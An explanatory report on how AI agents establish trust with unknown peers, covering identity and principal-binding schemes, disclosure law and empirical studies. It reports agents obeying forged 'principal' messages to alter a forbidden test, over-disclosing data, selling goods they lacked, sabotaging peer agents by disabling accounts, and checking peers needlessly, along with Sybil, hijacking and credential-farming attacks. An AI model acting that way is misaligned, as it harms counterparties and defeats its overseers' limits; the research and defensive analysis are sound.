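Hu and Rong sort the ways agents can establish trust into six kinds, which Kroehl lists as brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. The table applies them to the schemes above.

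| Kind | What the receiver relies on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | A signed statement about the agent that the receiver can check | AGNTCY's badge, MolTrust's envelope |
| **Claim** | The agent's own description of itself | An unsigned A2A card, an AGTP Tier 2 agent's stated organisation |
| **Proof** | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | A signature from a domain's key, remote attestation |
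| **Stake** | Something valuable that the agent loses if it cheats | A deposit, which neither AGTP nor ATI requires |
| **Reputation** | Reports of past conduct | AGTP's and MolTrust's scores |
| **Constraint** | Limits on what the agent can do | AGTP's query-only access |

The schemes mostly offer briefs, proofs and reputation. Stake is largely missing, although it would give a stranger with no history a way to make cheating expensive. Unlike the other five, constraint can protect a receiver that has been deceived about everything else. ATI, for example, lets outside organisations read certain records but not change them. With this rule, the system stopped 71% of unauthorised changes in the simulation, up from 16%. It missed the rest because the rule applied only when an agent used the database's write function.

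Few of these schemes are in wide use. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?*. That figure doesn't show how many agents have cards or how many cards are signed. AGNTCY's identity service is available, and MolTrust's has been running since March 2026, though a single company still operates MolTrust's registry. ANS had become a Linux Foundation project by November. AGTP is one person's draft that the IETF hasn't adopted, and its scoring method is unfinished.

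Agents are already trading without such proof. Kroehl cites a marketplace with no shared system for establishing trust, where 69,000 bots have made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total. The average transaction was about 30 cents, so a bot could be cheated many times before losing as much as the dental practice would on one carton of gloves.

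## Should agents have to reveal whom they act for?

Most of what an agent can prove leads back to a key or a domain, and anyone can get more of those. Principal binding goes further by creating a checkable link from an agent's identifier to the person or organisation responsible for the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a car's license plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. They stress that the link need not be public. A glove seller could have such a link without the dental practice ever seeing the owner's name.

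### What principal binding would achieve

Reid and colleagues describe how an agent could use a Sybil attack to manufacture a trusted counterparty. The agent's identities endorse one another and drown out any real customer's warning, so the business looks popular and a buyer's agent goes ahead with the deal. With principal binding, the reputation system could detect that all the endorsements lead back to one principal and disregard them, without having to identify that principal.

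Binding would also make identity laundering much harder. A seller that took the practice's $50 and registered again would still have the same principal, so it would keep its bad record. Buyers could then treat honest newcomers better, as in Friedman and Resnick's model with fixed names.

Finally, disclosure would give a victim somebody to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest that binding an agent to its principal could provide evidence that the agent made a contract on that principal's behalf. A marketplace could also act on behalf of several hundred buyers who had each lost too little to sue.

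Binding doesn't help much against hijacking. If an attacker hijacks the agents of ten honest companies to praise the same seller, the praise traces back to ten real, separate principals. Binding would at least let an investigator identify which companies to warn.

### Identifiers for individual agents

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent, so a record of who did what has to distinguish between them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving each agent a unique identifier, which could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed a version for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session with its own history. Its ID could also include or link to the system's documentation, the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created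 this one or that it created.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and each gives its ID to the phone service. When victims complain, investigators look up the IDs, follow the links back to the original agent, and get the user's details from the company that ran it. They acknowledge that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run his own agents without IDs, unless the phone service refused to connect them.

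Chan and colleagues would concentrate ID requirements on services where an agent can do the most harm, such as those that make large payments or contact people, rather than make IDs compulsory everywhere. Agents without IDs would keep some access, perhaps with a limit on how often they could use a service. This seems sensible while the technology is new. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

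### Objections to principal binding

If every agent gave its principal's name to every site it visited, sites could build detailed records of what people read and buy. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could endanger people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. A nurse who sends an agent to find out how to report her hospital has a good reason to withhold her name. These risks are a strong objection to making names public. The objection is weaker if names are disclosed only by court order, but somebody must still store them, and an attacker could steal them or a government could demand them.

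A requirement could also exclude people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Developers who run their own agents have no company to issue an ID, and Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. They suggest a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, as do Chan and colleagues. But Let's Encrypt is cheap to run partly because it checks only who controls a domain. Checking who a person is takes more work, and automation won't help someone who has no documents.

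Those who issue identities could also abuse their power. A hostile government, for example, could deny credentials to dissidents. The usual reply is to have several issuers, so that someone refused by one can go to another, but competition may make issuers careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Receivers would therefore need some way to audit issuers.

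A cheat could also hide behind a shell company. If registering one costs $200 and he takes $50 from each buyer, he profits from the fifth victim onward, or from the first if the order is for $5,000. Binding the agent to the people who control the company would make this harder, but he could pay somebody else to pose as the director.

Someone could also steal an honest company's credential. Chan and colleagues warn that people might then accuse the innocent owner, and say that an ID should not be conclusive evidence. The owner can cancel a stolen credential, but Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it has been cancelled. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

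Binding an agent to a principal can't guarantee that the principal is genuine, because people can use shell companies or stolen identities. But it can make a false identity cost more than a new key, which is enough to discourage small frauds.

Adler and colleagues argue that even a voluntary system could put pressure on dishonest agents, because agents with trustworthy principals would want to prove it and receivers would become suspicious of the rest. As with unsigned web requests, a missing credential would mean little until most honest agents had one. Receivers would then wrongly suspect the honest agents that still had none. The best way to protect those agents is to keep low-risk services open to agents without credentials.

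### Between a public name and no name

A receiver often needs to recognise a principal, or know that somebody can find it, but doesn't need its name. Several designs partly meet this need.

| Design | What the receiver learns | Can it tell that two agents share a principal? | Can a victim find the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public name** | Who the principal is | Yes | Yes |
| **Name held by an intermediary** | That the intermediary knows who the principal is | Only if the intermediary reveals it | Yes, if the intermediary agrees or a court orders it |
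| **Stable pseudonym** | That this is the same party as before | No, if the principal can have several pseudonyms | No |
| **Personhood credential** | That a real person is behind the agent | Yes, if both use the same credential at the same service | No |

Internet providers already act as intermediaries of this kind when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask for the identity of an agent's principal and on what grounds. How well the arrangement protects privacy depends largely on those rules.

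A stable pseudonym is a lasting identifier that has a track record but doesn't reveal its owner's name. A seller known only as G-417 could have made 300 good deliveries and have a strong reason to protect that record. But its owner could also be G-418 and G-419, so somebody has to limit how many pseudonyms each person gets. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers set this limit separately for each field of activity. With a personhood credential, a person enrols once and then gets a separate pseudonym at each service.

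### How a personhood credential hides its holder and prevents duplicates

Adler and colleagues describe one way to build such a credential with existing cryptography. Suppose the glove importer's owner wants to register an agent at an online marketplace.

1. She applies to an issuer, such as a government office. It checks that she is a real person and hasn't had a credential from it before. It could do this with her tax number, a fingerprint or iris scan, or people who vouch for her.
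2. Her phone generates a key pair. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys, and the private key stays on her phone.
3. When she registers at the marketplace, her phone combines her private key with the marketplace's name to calculate a code, called a nullifier. The same key and name always produce the same code.
4. Her phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she has the private key for one of the public keys on the list, and that she used it to calculate the code.
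5. The marketplace checks the proof and searches its records for the code. If it finds the code, she has registered before.

The marketplace never learns which key on the list is hers, and can't work it out from the code. Another marketplace would receive a different code, so the two couldn't match their records by code, even with the issuer's help. They might still recognise her by other means, such as her browser's settings.

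Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers, because a single one would have too much power and hold too much information. A person can therefore hold a few credentials, but not thousands. If a marketplace gives every new agent $50 of credit, accepts credentials from five issuers, and allows one agent per credential, one person can honestly collect at most $250.

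This privacy also protects cheats. If the marketplace suspends the importer's owner, it can recognise her code when she tries to return, but she can join another marketplace with a clean record. Her victims can't use the credential to find her and sue her either. A personhood credential is therefore better at exposing duplicate agents than at holding their owners accountable.

A credential showing that a person is involved is also a poor fit for companies. One employee's credential doesn't show that the importer approved the sale. For that, the agent needs a delegation credential from the importer.

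### What happens when someone lends or sells a credential?

A personhood credential shows that a person registered, but it can't show who or what is using the account now. Adler and colleagues welcome some uses of these credentials by agents. A holder can openly authorize her own agent, and a marketplace can suspend her if she fails to deal with harm the agent does.

She could also pass the check and secretly hand the account to somebody else's agent. If services don't limit how many accounts a credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people pass the checks on behalf of bots. People already do something similar with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, solving them for a fraction of a cent each.

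Limiting each credential to one agent in a marketplace makes people less willing to lend their credentials, because the lender gives up her own place and takes the blame for whatever the borrower does. But someone who never planned to trade in gloves loses little by lending her place in a glove marketplace, and a suspension there won't affect her anywhere else. An attacker who wants 1,000 agents and has five credentials must obtain another 995. If each agent gets $50 of credit, he can profit whenever a credential costs him less than $50.

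Issuers can reduce the value of a bought credential by making it expire soon or by regularly checking that the original holder still has it. If they replace lost credentials too easily, people can sell one, report it lost and get another. But overly strict replacement rules may lock someone who loses her phone out of services she relies on.

Giving each principal a limited number of pseudonyms would probably be enough for most dealings between agents, because receivers mainly need to know how many principals they are dealing with and recognise those who return. Requiring a principal's name is easier to justify when a single deal could cause a loss worth taking to court. Even then, an intermediary could hold the name until somebody has a legal reason to see it.

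### What the law requires

A duty to disclose that one is an AI is much weaker than a duty to say whom one acts for. An agent can meet the weaker duty with one line at the top of its first message, and the reader still won't know whom the agent represents.

American bot laws have mostly imposed the weaker duty, which is to disclose that a bot is being used but not whom it acts for. California's 2018 law, as passed, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that unpassed federal bills on bot disclosure would have required people to disclose their use of AI but not who they were. Several states have passed further AI disclosure rules since then, so an operator's duties in late 2026 may differ from those in 2024.

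Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design any that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule exempts cases where this is obvious and some law enforcement uses. The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out when the guidelines were still in draft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further, saying that providers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI is firmly established, but the Act doesn't mention principals, so the duty to name them rests on the Commission's interpretation.

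Both duties concern dealings with people. The guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems when the output isn't meant to reach a person. If the glove seller's agent exchanges only stock data with the practice's agent, it probably doesn't have to disclose anything. If it emails an offer that a receptionist may read, it should disclose what it is and whom it acts for. This is less clear when a message passes through several agents, because the guidelines also cover some chains in which only the last agent deals with a person. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent should identify itself wherever that is reasonably likely.

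The guidelines encourage agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way "to the extent feasible", and mention the EU's digital identity wallets as one method, but they don't require proof. An agent that only writes the wholesaler's name in its message may therefore satisfy the guidelines if it does act for the wholesaler. When the buyer decides whether to pay, it can't distinguish that message from one sent by an impostor, though a false name may give it grounds for a complaint.

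## How do AI agents treat other agents they cannot verify?

When a buying agent receives a message that names a well-known wholesaler and offers gloves for $50, its language model has to decide whether to trust the message, unless the operator has already set a rule for such cases. Researchers have tested many models in roughly this position. In 2025, they mostly found that agents told peers too much and did what peers asked. The results for 2026 models are more mixed. Some models still act on almost any claim, some hardly ever do, and several waste money on checking peers when the check can't help.

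### What an agent discloses when told to trust

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) paired a custodian agent, which held sensitive information, with a seeker agent that needed some of it for a task. In one scenario, the seeker is a project manager who wants to know what a team costs. The total payroll is enough to answer this, so sharing names, individual salaries or home addresses would reveal more than the task needs. In another, the seeker asks for an access code to repair part of a submarine, and the custodian has to decide whether to release it.

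The study covered 19 scenarios set in companies, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, with 1,488 exchanges between agents and no people taking part. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high) and measured how often the custodian disclosed more than the task needed.

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT** | 5% | 34% | 41% |
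| **DeepSeek** | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| **Qwen** | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The table shows results from AgentScope, one of three software frameworks the researchers used to connect the agents. The framework made a large difference. At low trust, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of exchanges under AgentScope, 26% under LangGraph and 38% under AutoGen. The study had only about four exchanges for each combination of scenario, model, framework and trust level, so its results for single scenarios are rough. But the rate of excessive disclosure rose from low to high trust in all four models and all three frameworks.

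The researchers set the custodian's trust by instruction, rather than having it watch the seeker or check its credentials. The same setting determined how strictly the custodian screened requests and how much detail it added to its answers, so part of the increase in disclosure follows from the design. The study is good evidence about what can happen when an operator tells its agent to cooperate closely with peers, but it can't show how far an agent would trust a stranger without such an instruction.

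Xu and colleagues also report that more trust made the agents better at their tasks, which would be a benefit to weigh against the disclosures. The gain is plausible, but their figures don't establish it, because the success rates they give for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its disclosure rates, and they cite the chart of disclosure rates as the source.

Two defences have been tried with DeepSeek and Llama. One splits the sensitive information among several custodian agents, so that an agent seeking it needs pieces from a minimum number of them to reconstruct it. The other adds a guardian agent, which advises the custodian on confidentiality and checks its answers before the custodian sends them.

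| Disclosure beyond what the task needed | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek, no defence** | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| **DeepSeek, split information** | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| **DeepSeek, guardian** | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| **Llama, no defence** | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| **Llama, split information** | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| **Llama, guardian** | 9% | 24% | 36% |

At high trust, each defence cut Llama's rate of over-disclosure by about half and DeepSeek's by about a fifth. Splitting the information made the low-trust results worse. The researchers attribute this to their strict measure, which counted the custodians' extra messages to one another as slight exposure. They recommend using both defences together but tested them only separately. Even with a defence, the custodian disclosed too much in more than a third of high-trust exchanges, so lowering the instructed trust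 reduced over-disclosure more than either defence did.

### Harmful requests from a peer

Disclosing a salary is a mistake of judgement about a legitimate task, whereas Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested requests that an agent should refuse whoever makes them. Of the 18 models they tested, all current in July 2025, 17 carried out a harmful request from a user, 15 carried out one in a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 carried out one from a peer agent.

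Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peers as inherently trustworthy, because some models carried out requests from a peer that they had refused from a user or a document. But only one model had refused the user and only three had refused the document, so at most four models provide evidence of special trust in peers. The requesting agent also belonged to the same system as the agent that obeyed it, so it was more like a colleague than a stranger. The study gives stronger evidence that nearly every model of the time followed instructions regardless of their source.

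The closest tests of late-2026 models suggest that this result no longer applies to every model, though they don't repeat the experiment. In September 2026, Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software to repair (*The Troy Moment*, 2026). Each task included a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions prohibited changing the test. In some runs, the agent also read that a peer had changed the test and had either gone unpunished or had the change blocked and reversed. None of the three models followed the peer's example in any of 104 such runs.

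A peer's example puts less pressure on an agent than a request does, and some of the instructions included a statement that a peer's behavior gives no permission, but the models behaved the same way without it. Zhang also had teams of three agents work on the same code and share a message board. When one agent reported a fault, the others usually inspected the code before they agreed or changed course. A buying agent often can't make an equivalent check because it can't look inside the seller's warehouse.

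### Names and titles that the sender wrote itself

A model receives a claim such as "authorized by head office" as part of the message text and may give it weight even though nobody has checked it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live deployment of six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information, and were fooled by someone impersonating an owner. Some also passed unsafe practices and a libellous story on to other agents.

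The agents withstood other attempts. They refused to help forge an email, rejected some social engineering, and once coordinated with one another about a suspicious request. The researchers were searching for failures and didn't measure how often they occur, so an operator can't use the study to estimate how likely its own agent is to obey an impostor. Most of the instructions came from people, not other agents, but an agent in a chat channel sees a display name in either case. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority.

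In one set of runs in Zhang's experiment, the agent received a message signed "principal" permitting it to change the forbidden test. Nothing showed that its principal had sent the message. Fable never made the change in 20 runs and rejected the permission because of its doubtful origin. Sol made it in 2 of 18, both times when it had unrestricted tools. Gemini made it in 1 of 14 and reversed it on its next turn. In total, the agents made the change in 3 of 52 runs after the forged message, but never after the peer's example. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that an agent that ignores its peers can still obey someone who claims to be its principal.

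An impostor may succeed more often with a less obvious attack. In the 2025 disclosure study, custodians disclosed too much in 20% of exchanges involving open impersonation, but in 41% of those with an unexpected or urgent request. Xu and colleagues think obvious signs of an attack made the impersonation easier to detect. An agent might therefore refuse a seller that demands data as "the system administrator" but give its delivery address to one that says it needs the address quickly to hold the last carton of gloves.

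### Does a verified identity help the model decide?

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use proof of identity sensibly. In a typical task, the agent receives a message that someone has approved payment of a $100 expense. It can request the payment, take a safer step such as seeking verification, or do nothing. The researchers ran each of 60 tasks twice, once with the message's claim true and once with it false. The model saw the same message both times, so it could not tell which was which.

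They published the results in October 2026. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim.

| Model | Unsigned claim | Claim with a verified identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 0% |
| **Nemotron 3 Super** | 50% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The verified identity didn't make any of the models better at separating true claims from false ones. Nemotron stopped acting on false claims, but it also acted on true ones 57 percentage points less often. With irrelevant information attached instead, it acted in 83.3% of cases, whether the claim was true or false. This looks more like an erratic reaction to labels than a judgement about who sent the message. Llama acted on false claims about 52 percentage points less often when credentials were out of date or inapplicable than when they were valid, but it acted just as often with no credentials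 as with valid ones.

In another test, the message showed a verified identity and delegated authority. This made Claude and Nemotron more likely to act on false claims, by 33 to 42 percentage points, and on true claims by about the same amount. The extra trust may be reasonable if the receiving agent's principal has told it to follow that authority. But an attacker who hijacks an agent with good credentials would also benefit from that trust, and the model couldn't detect the hijacking.

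Software outside the model protected the money more reliably. When the required approvals were invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but a program that checked the approvals blocked every request. The program checked who had signed, exactly what they had approved and whether the approvals were current. It couldn't check whether the claim was true, so a false claim with valid approvals from hijacked signers could still pass.

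These tests only partly show whether the 2025 results still hold. Obedience to peers is no longer universal, at least in these settings, since Fable 5.1 never accepted a forged permission and Sonnet 5 never acted on an unsigned false claim. But Sonnet 5 acted on many more false claims when the message showed delegated authority, and Llama 4 acted on almost every unsigned one. A receiver that doesn't know how its own model behaves can't assume the model will be careful just because it is recent.

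### Can agents tell which peer is lying?

A liar is easier to detect when other sources cover the same facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the other scouts' reports.

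As lies became more frequent in the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models were generally less gullible. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that several other models can also learn from a peer's record. On very hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash used past exchanges to pick the most reliable of four peers more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

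These results are encouraging for long-running teams, but they don't help much when agents first meet. A new agent selling gloves has no past exchanges to study, and it may control any agents that vouch for it.

### A simulated market of strangers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that trade with strangers in a simulated market, where 100 agents buy and sell second-hand goods. The agents can read listings and messages, ask for photos, look up one another's ratings and haggle. After 30 simulated days, the researchers switched 20 of the agents to the model under test and ran the market for another week. They published results in October 2026 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four OpenAI models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5).

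Under ordinary instructions, both sides confirmed 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals as complete even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% overall and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per tested agent also rose, from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of goods the seller had never held.

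The 15.4% is perhaps the more worrying figure, because nobody had told those sellers to cheat. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and sales targets and deadlines made every model do so more often. The market doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so an agent that loses track of its stock can break a promise without intending to deceive. An agent may therefore fail to deliver even if its principal is honest.

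Prepaying makes sense for the dental practice only if the probability that the seller keeps its side of the deal is above about 0.96. In this market, that probability was at most about 0.85 under ordinary instructions. The comparison is rough because a buyer who gets a phone in worse condition than promised loses only part of the price, whereas the practice would lose all of it if no gloves arrived.

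Buyers are partly to blame. Wang and colleagues found agents confirming deals before inspecting the goods or before the delivery date. But buyers could not inspect shipped goods before confirming, so gullibility doesn't fully explain the completed bad deals.

### Scoring messages by their content

A receiver that can't check who sent a message can still examine the message itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, a method that scores each message for six problems: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language.

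The method judges a message from a model's attention patterns rather than by asking the model for its opinion. When a language model reads text, many internal components called attention heads determine how much weight it gives to each word. He et al. found that bad messages attract more attention than good ones, and that different problems activate different heads. They trained a simple statistical classifier on these patterns for each of six problems. The system drops a message if any of the six scores is above its threshold. For facts it cannot classify confidently, it uses a second model that can search the web.

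In tests with teams of agents running the small model Llama-3.1-8B, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. Asking a model to rate the messages directly caught only about 50% to 68%. One type of attack, which alters messages in transit between agents, succeeded 74% to 95% of the time without A-Trust and 14% to 25% with it. Three other types plant mistakes in the agents' work. In one mathematics test, such an attack raised the error rate from 44% to 79%, and A-Trust reduced it to 51%.

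But A-Trust also flagged between 7% and 10% of messages when there was no attack, and error rates on ordinary tasks rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one message in 100 is malicious, and the system catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 8% of the rest, only about one in ten flagged messages will be malicious.

Keeping a record for each agent reduces this problem. He et al. removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In their tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. It suits a fixed team better than an open market, because a stranger that intends to cheat once doesn't stay for 20 queries, and one that expects removal can register again.

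The glove offer also shows the limits of judging a message by its content. "We have your usual gloves at $50 a carton, payable in advance" is relevant, clear, unbiased, logical and well written, but it is true only if the seller has the gloves in its warehouse. An agent is unlikely to learn that from the wording or a web search.

### How much does excessive suspicion cost?

An agent that trusts no one avoids these frauds, but it also wastes effort and loses good deals. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured suspicion by how much agents paid to check their teammates. In her game, four agents each know one part of a password that lets them all escape. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's part, or submit the whole password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If no agent submits a password, the game kills one at random.

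Three of the agents ran on the same model, and Chen controlled how reliable the fourth was. She compared agents that remembered playing a series of games with a consistently reliable teammate to copies that remembered nothing between games, so the teammate was a stranger to them each time.

| Model | Checks per game with no memory | Checks per game after a reliable record |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.9 | 1.3 |
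| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The first column is the closest these studies come to measuring a default. It differs by a factor of three between models given the same game and the same information. Four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% as the teammate proved reliable, but Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. In the games where the teammate sometimes failed, Flash's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99% came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password.

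Hesitating does far more harm in the game than in most purchases. If the buying agent hesitates over a $50 carton, the practice pays $52 elsewhere. Chen accepts that the scores depend on her game's payoffs, and the models she tested are no longer the newest. Still, the result is evidence against requiring agents to check everything, at least where delay does a lot of harm.

A bad experience can also make an agent suspicious of peers that did nothing wrong. After the teammate failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at it, but Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team again. For the two Claude models, two failures in a row also did more lasting damage to trust than two failures further apart. An honest newcomer that arrives just after a burst of fraud might therefore be trusted less than one that arrives a month later. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that remembering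 more can make agents less cooperative. In its three-player game about contributing to a common fund, an agent with a short memory kept trying to sustain cooperation while outnumbered by two agents that remembered 40 times as much past play.

Newer models can still check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) reports tests of seven models on 324 scenarios in which an agent decides whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The model is given the rules and the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In 32 of the scenarios, the agent could make a check that wasn't worth its cost. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

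More than half of the needless checks would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the agent's later decisions. The buying agent would make the same mistake if it paid 50 cents to investigate a seller whose price it was going to reject anyway. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so language models don't inevitably check too much. Real receivers have a harder problem than Sol did, because nobody tells them how often strangers cheat. Models also sometimes checked too little. Chu and Huang found that Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a check that was worth making.

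AI agents can mistake other agents for adversaries and sabotage them. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to convert one piece of software, but told each to use a different programming language and didn't mention the others. Every model tested soon assumed that its peers were obstructing it on purpose, and began disabling their accounts or killing their programs. The peers were following their own instructions, not acting maliciously. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after locking the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

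Making agents more skeptical in general would not solve this and could worsen another failure that Anthropic measured. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as in hiring. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Disbelief may not explain every mistake, because some agents may have failed to mention what they knew. But a group can succeed only if its members will believe one honest agent that contradicts the rest, and agents trained to dismiss unsupported claims from their peers would also dismiss that agent's claims.

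## How much can an unknown agent safely be allowed to do?

Some language models act on almost any claim a stranger makes, so a service that relies on a model's judgement to protect its money and data also needs limits that still apply after an attacker has fooled the model. How tight those limits should be depends on what the agent is trying to do, what a new identity costs, and how soon somebody would notice fraud.

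### Zero trust and least privilege

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide written for the US standards institute NIST, explains that an intruder who got past the outer defences of an older company network could move freely from one system to the next. It compares this to an airport, where passengers pass through security once and can then walk around the whole boarding area.

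Under zero trust, an agent gets no access just for being inside the network. The system checks each request and grants only the access the task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Proving the agent's identity to one resource doesn't give it access to any other.

Suppose the glove importer's sales agent logs in to an online marketplace and asks to change the price of its gloves. A program called a policy engine checks who is asking, what the request is and how the agent has behaved, and allows the change. If the agent then asks for a list of buyers' addresses, the engine makes a new decision, and the valid login doesn't entitle the agent to the list.

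Rose and colleagues apply these principles only to work done within an organisation or with its partners. An organisation can't impose its internal rules on the general public, so a shop can't make every visitor enrol before seeing a price, but it can still check each action separately.

These checks have to cover the details of a request, because an attacker may hijack an agent with valid credentials and divert it from its assigned task (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent can see, which recipients and amounts it can enter, how much data it gets back, and what it can delegate. For example, the marketplace could let a sales agent issue refunds only for its own orders, up to the price paid and to the original card.

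A service also can't count on honest agents to ask for little access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time.

### Microsoft's default for agents

Many organisations manage their logins with Microsoft's Entra system. Before an agent can open a mailbox or a file, it must request an access token, a temporary pass for that resource. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every such request unless an administrator has set a policy that blocks it. A new agent that nobody has classified faces the same controls as a fully vetted one.

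The warning applies to agents in an organisation's own directory, not to unknown agents from the internet. A token doesn't give an agent full access, because the resource still checks what the agent is allowed to do. But an attacker who hijacks one of these agents, or registers a rogue one, has one fewer barrier to get past.

Administrators can reverse the default by blocking all agents except those they have approved. Microsoft suggests first running the policy in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. This safer default requires a paid licence. *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August the wording about the licence changed from "starting soon" to a current requirement.

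The policy also has gaps. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, it doesn't cover an agent that uses an API key (a password for software) to reach a resource without going through Entra. When an agent uses its own identity, the policy can only block it or let it through, whereas Entra can ask a person for a second proof of identity.

### Calculating a newcomer allowance

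The newcomer allowance is the most that an agent with no record can gain or damage before the receiver notices. The limit derived here comes from simple arithmetic and is not an established standard.

Let c be the cost of a new identity, A the most the agent can take in one dealing, and d the number of dealings before somebody notices the fraud. A cheat takes up to A × d, abandons the identity and loses c. Fraud therefore pays whenever

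A × d > c,

so the service has to keep A at or below c/d.

Suppose c is $0.05, roughly the fee for one rating in Ethereum's agent registry. If the service notices fraud after five dealings, A, the most a seller can take in one dealing, can be no more than one cent, which rules out nearly all trade. If each new seller instead pays a $100 deposit, refundable if it behaves, A can be $20 ($100/5). A seller that cheats five buyers at that limit makes no profit, because it forfeits a deposit equal to the $100 it took.

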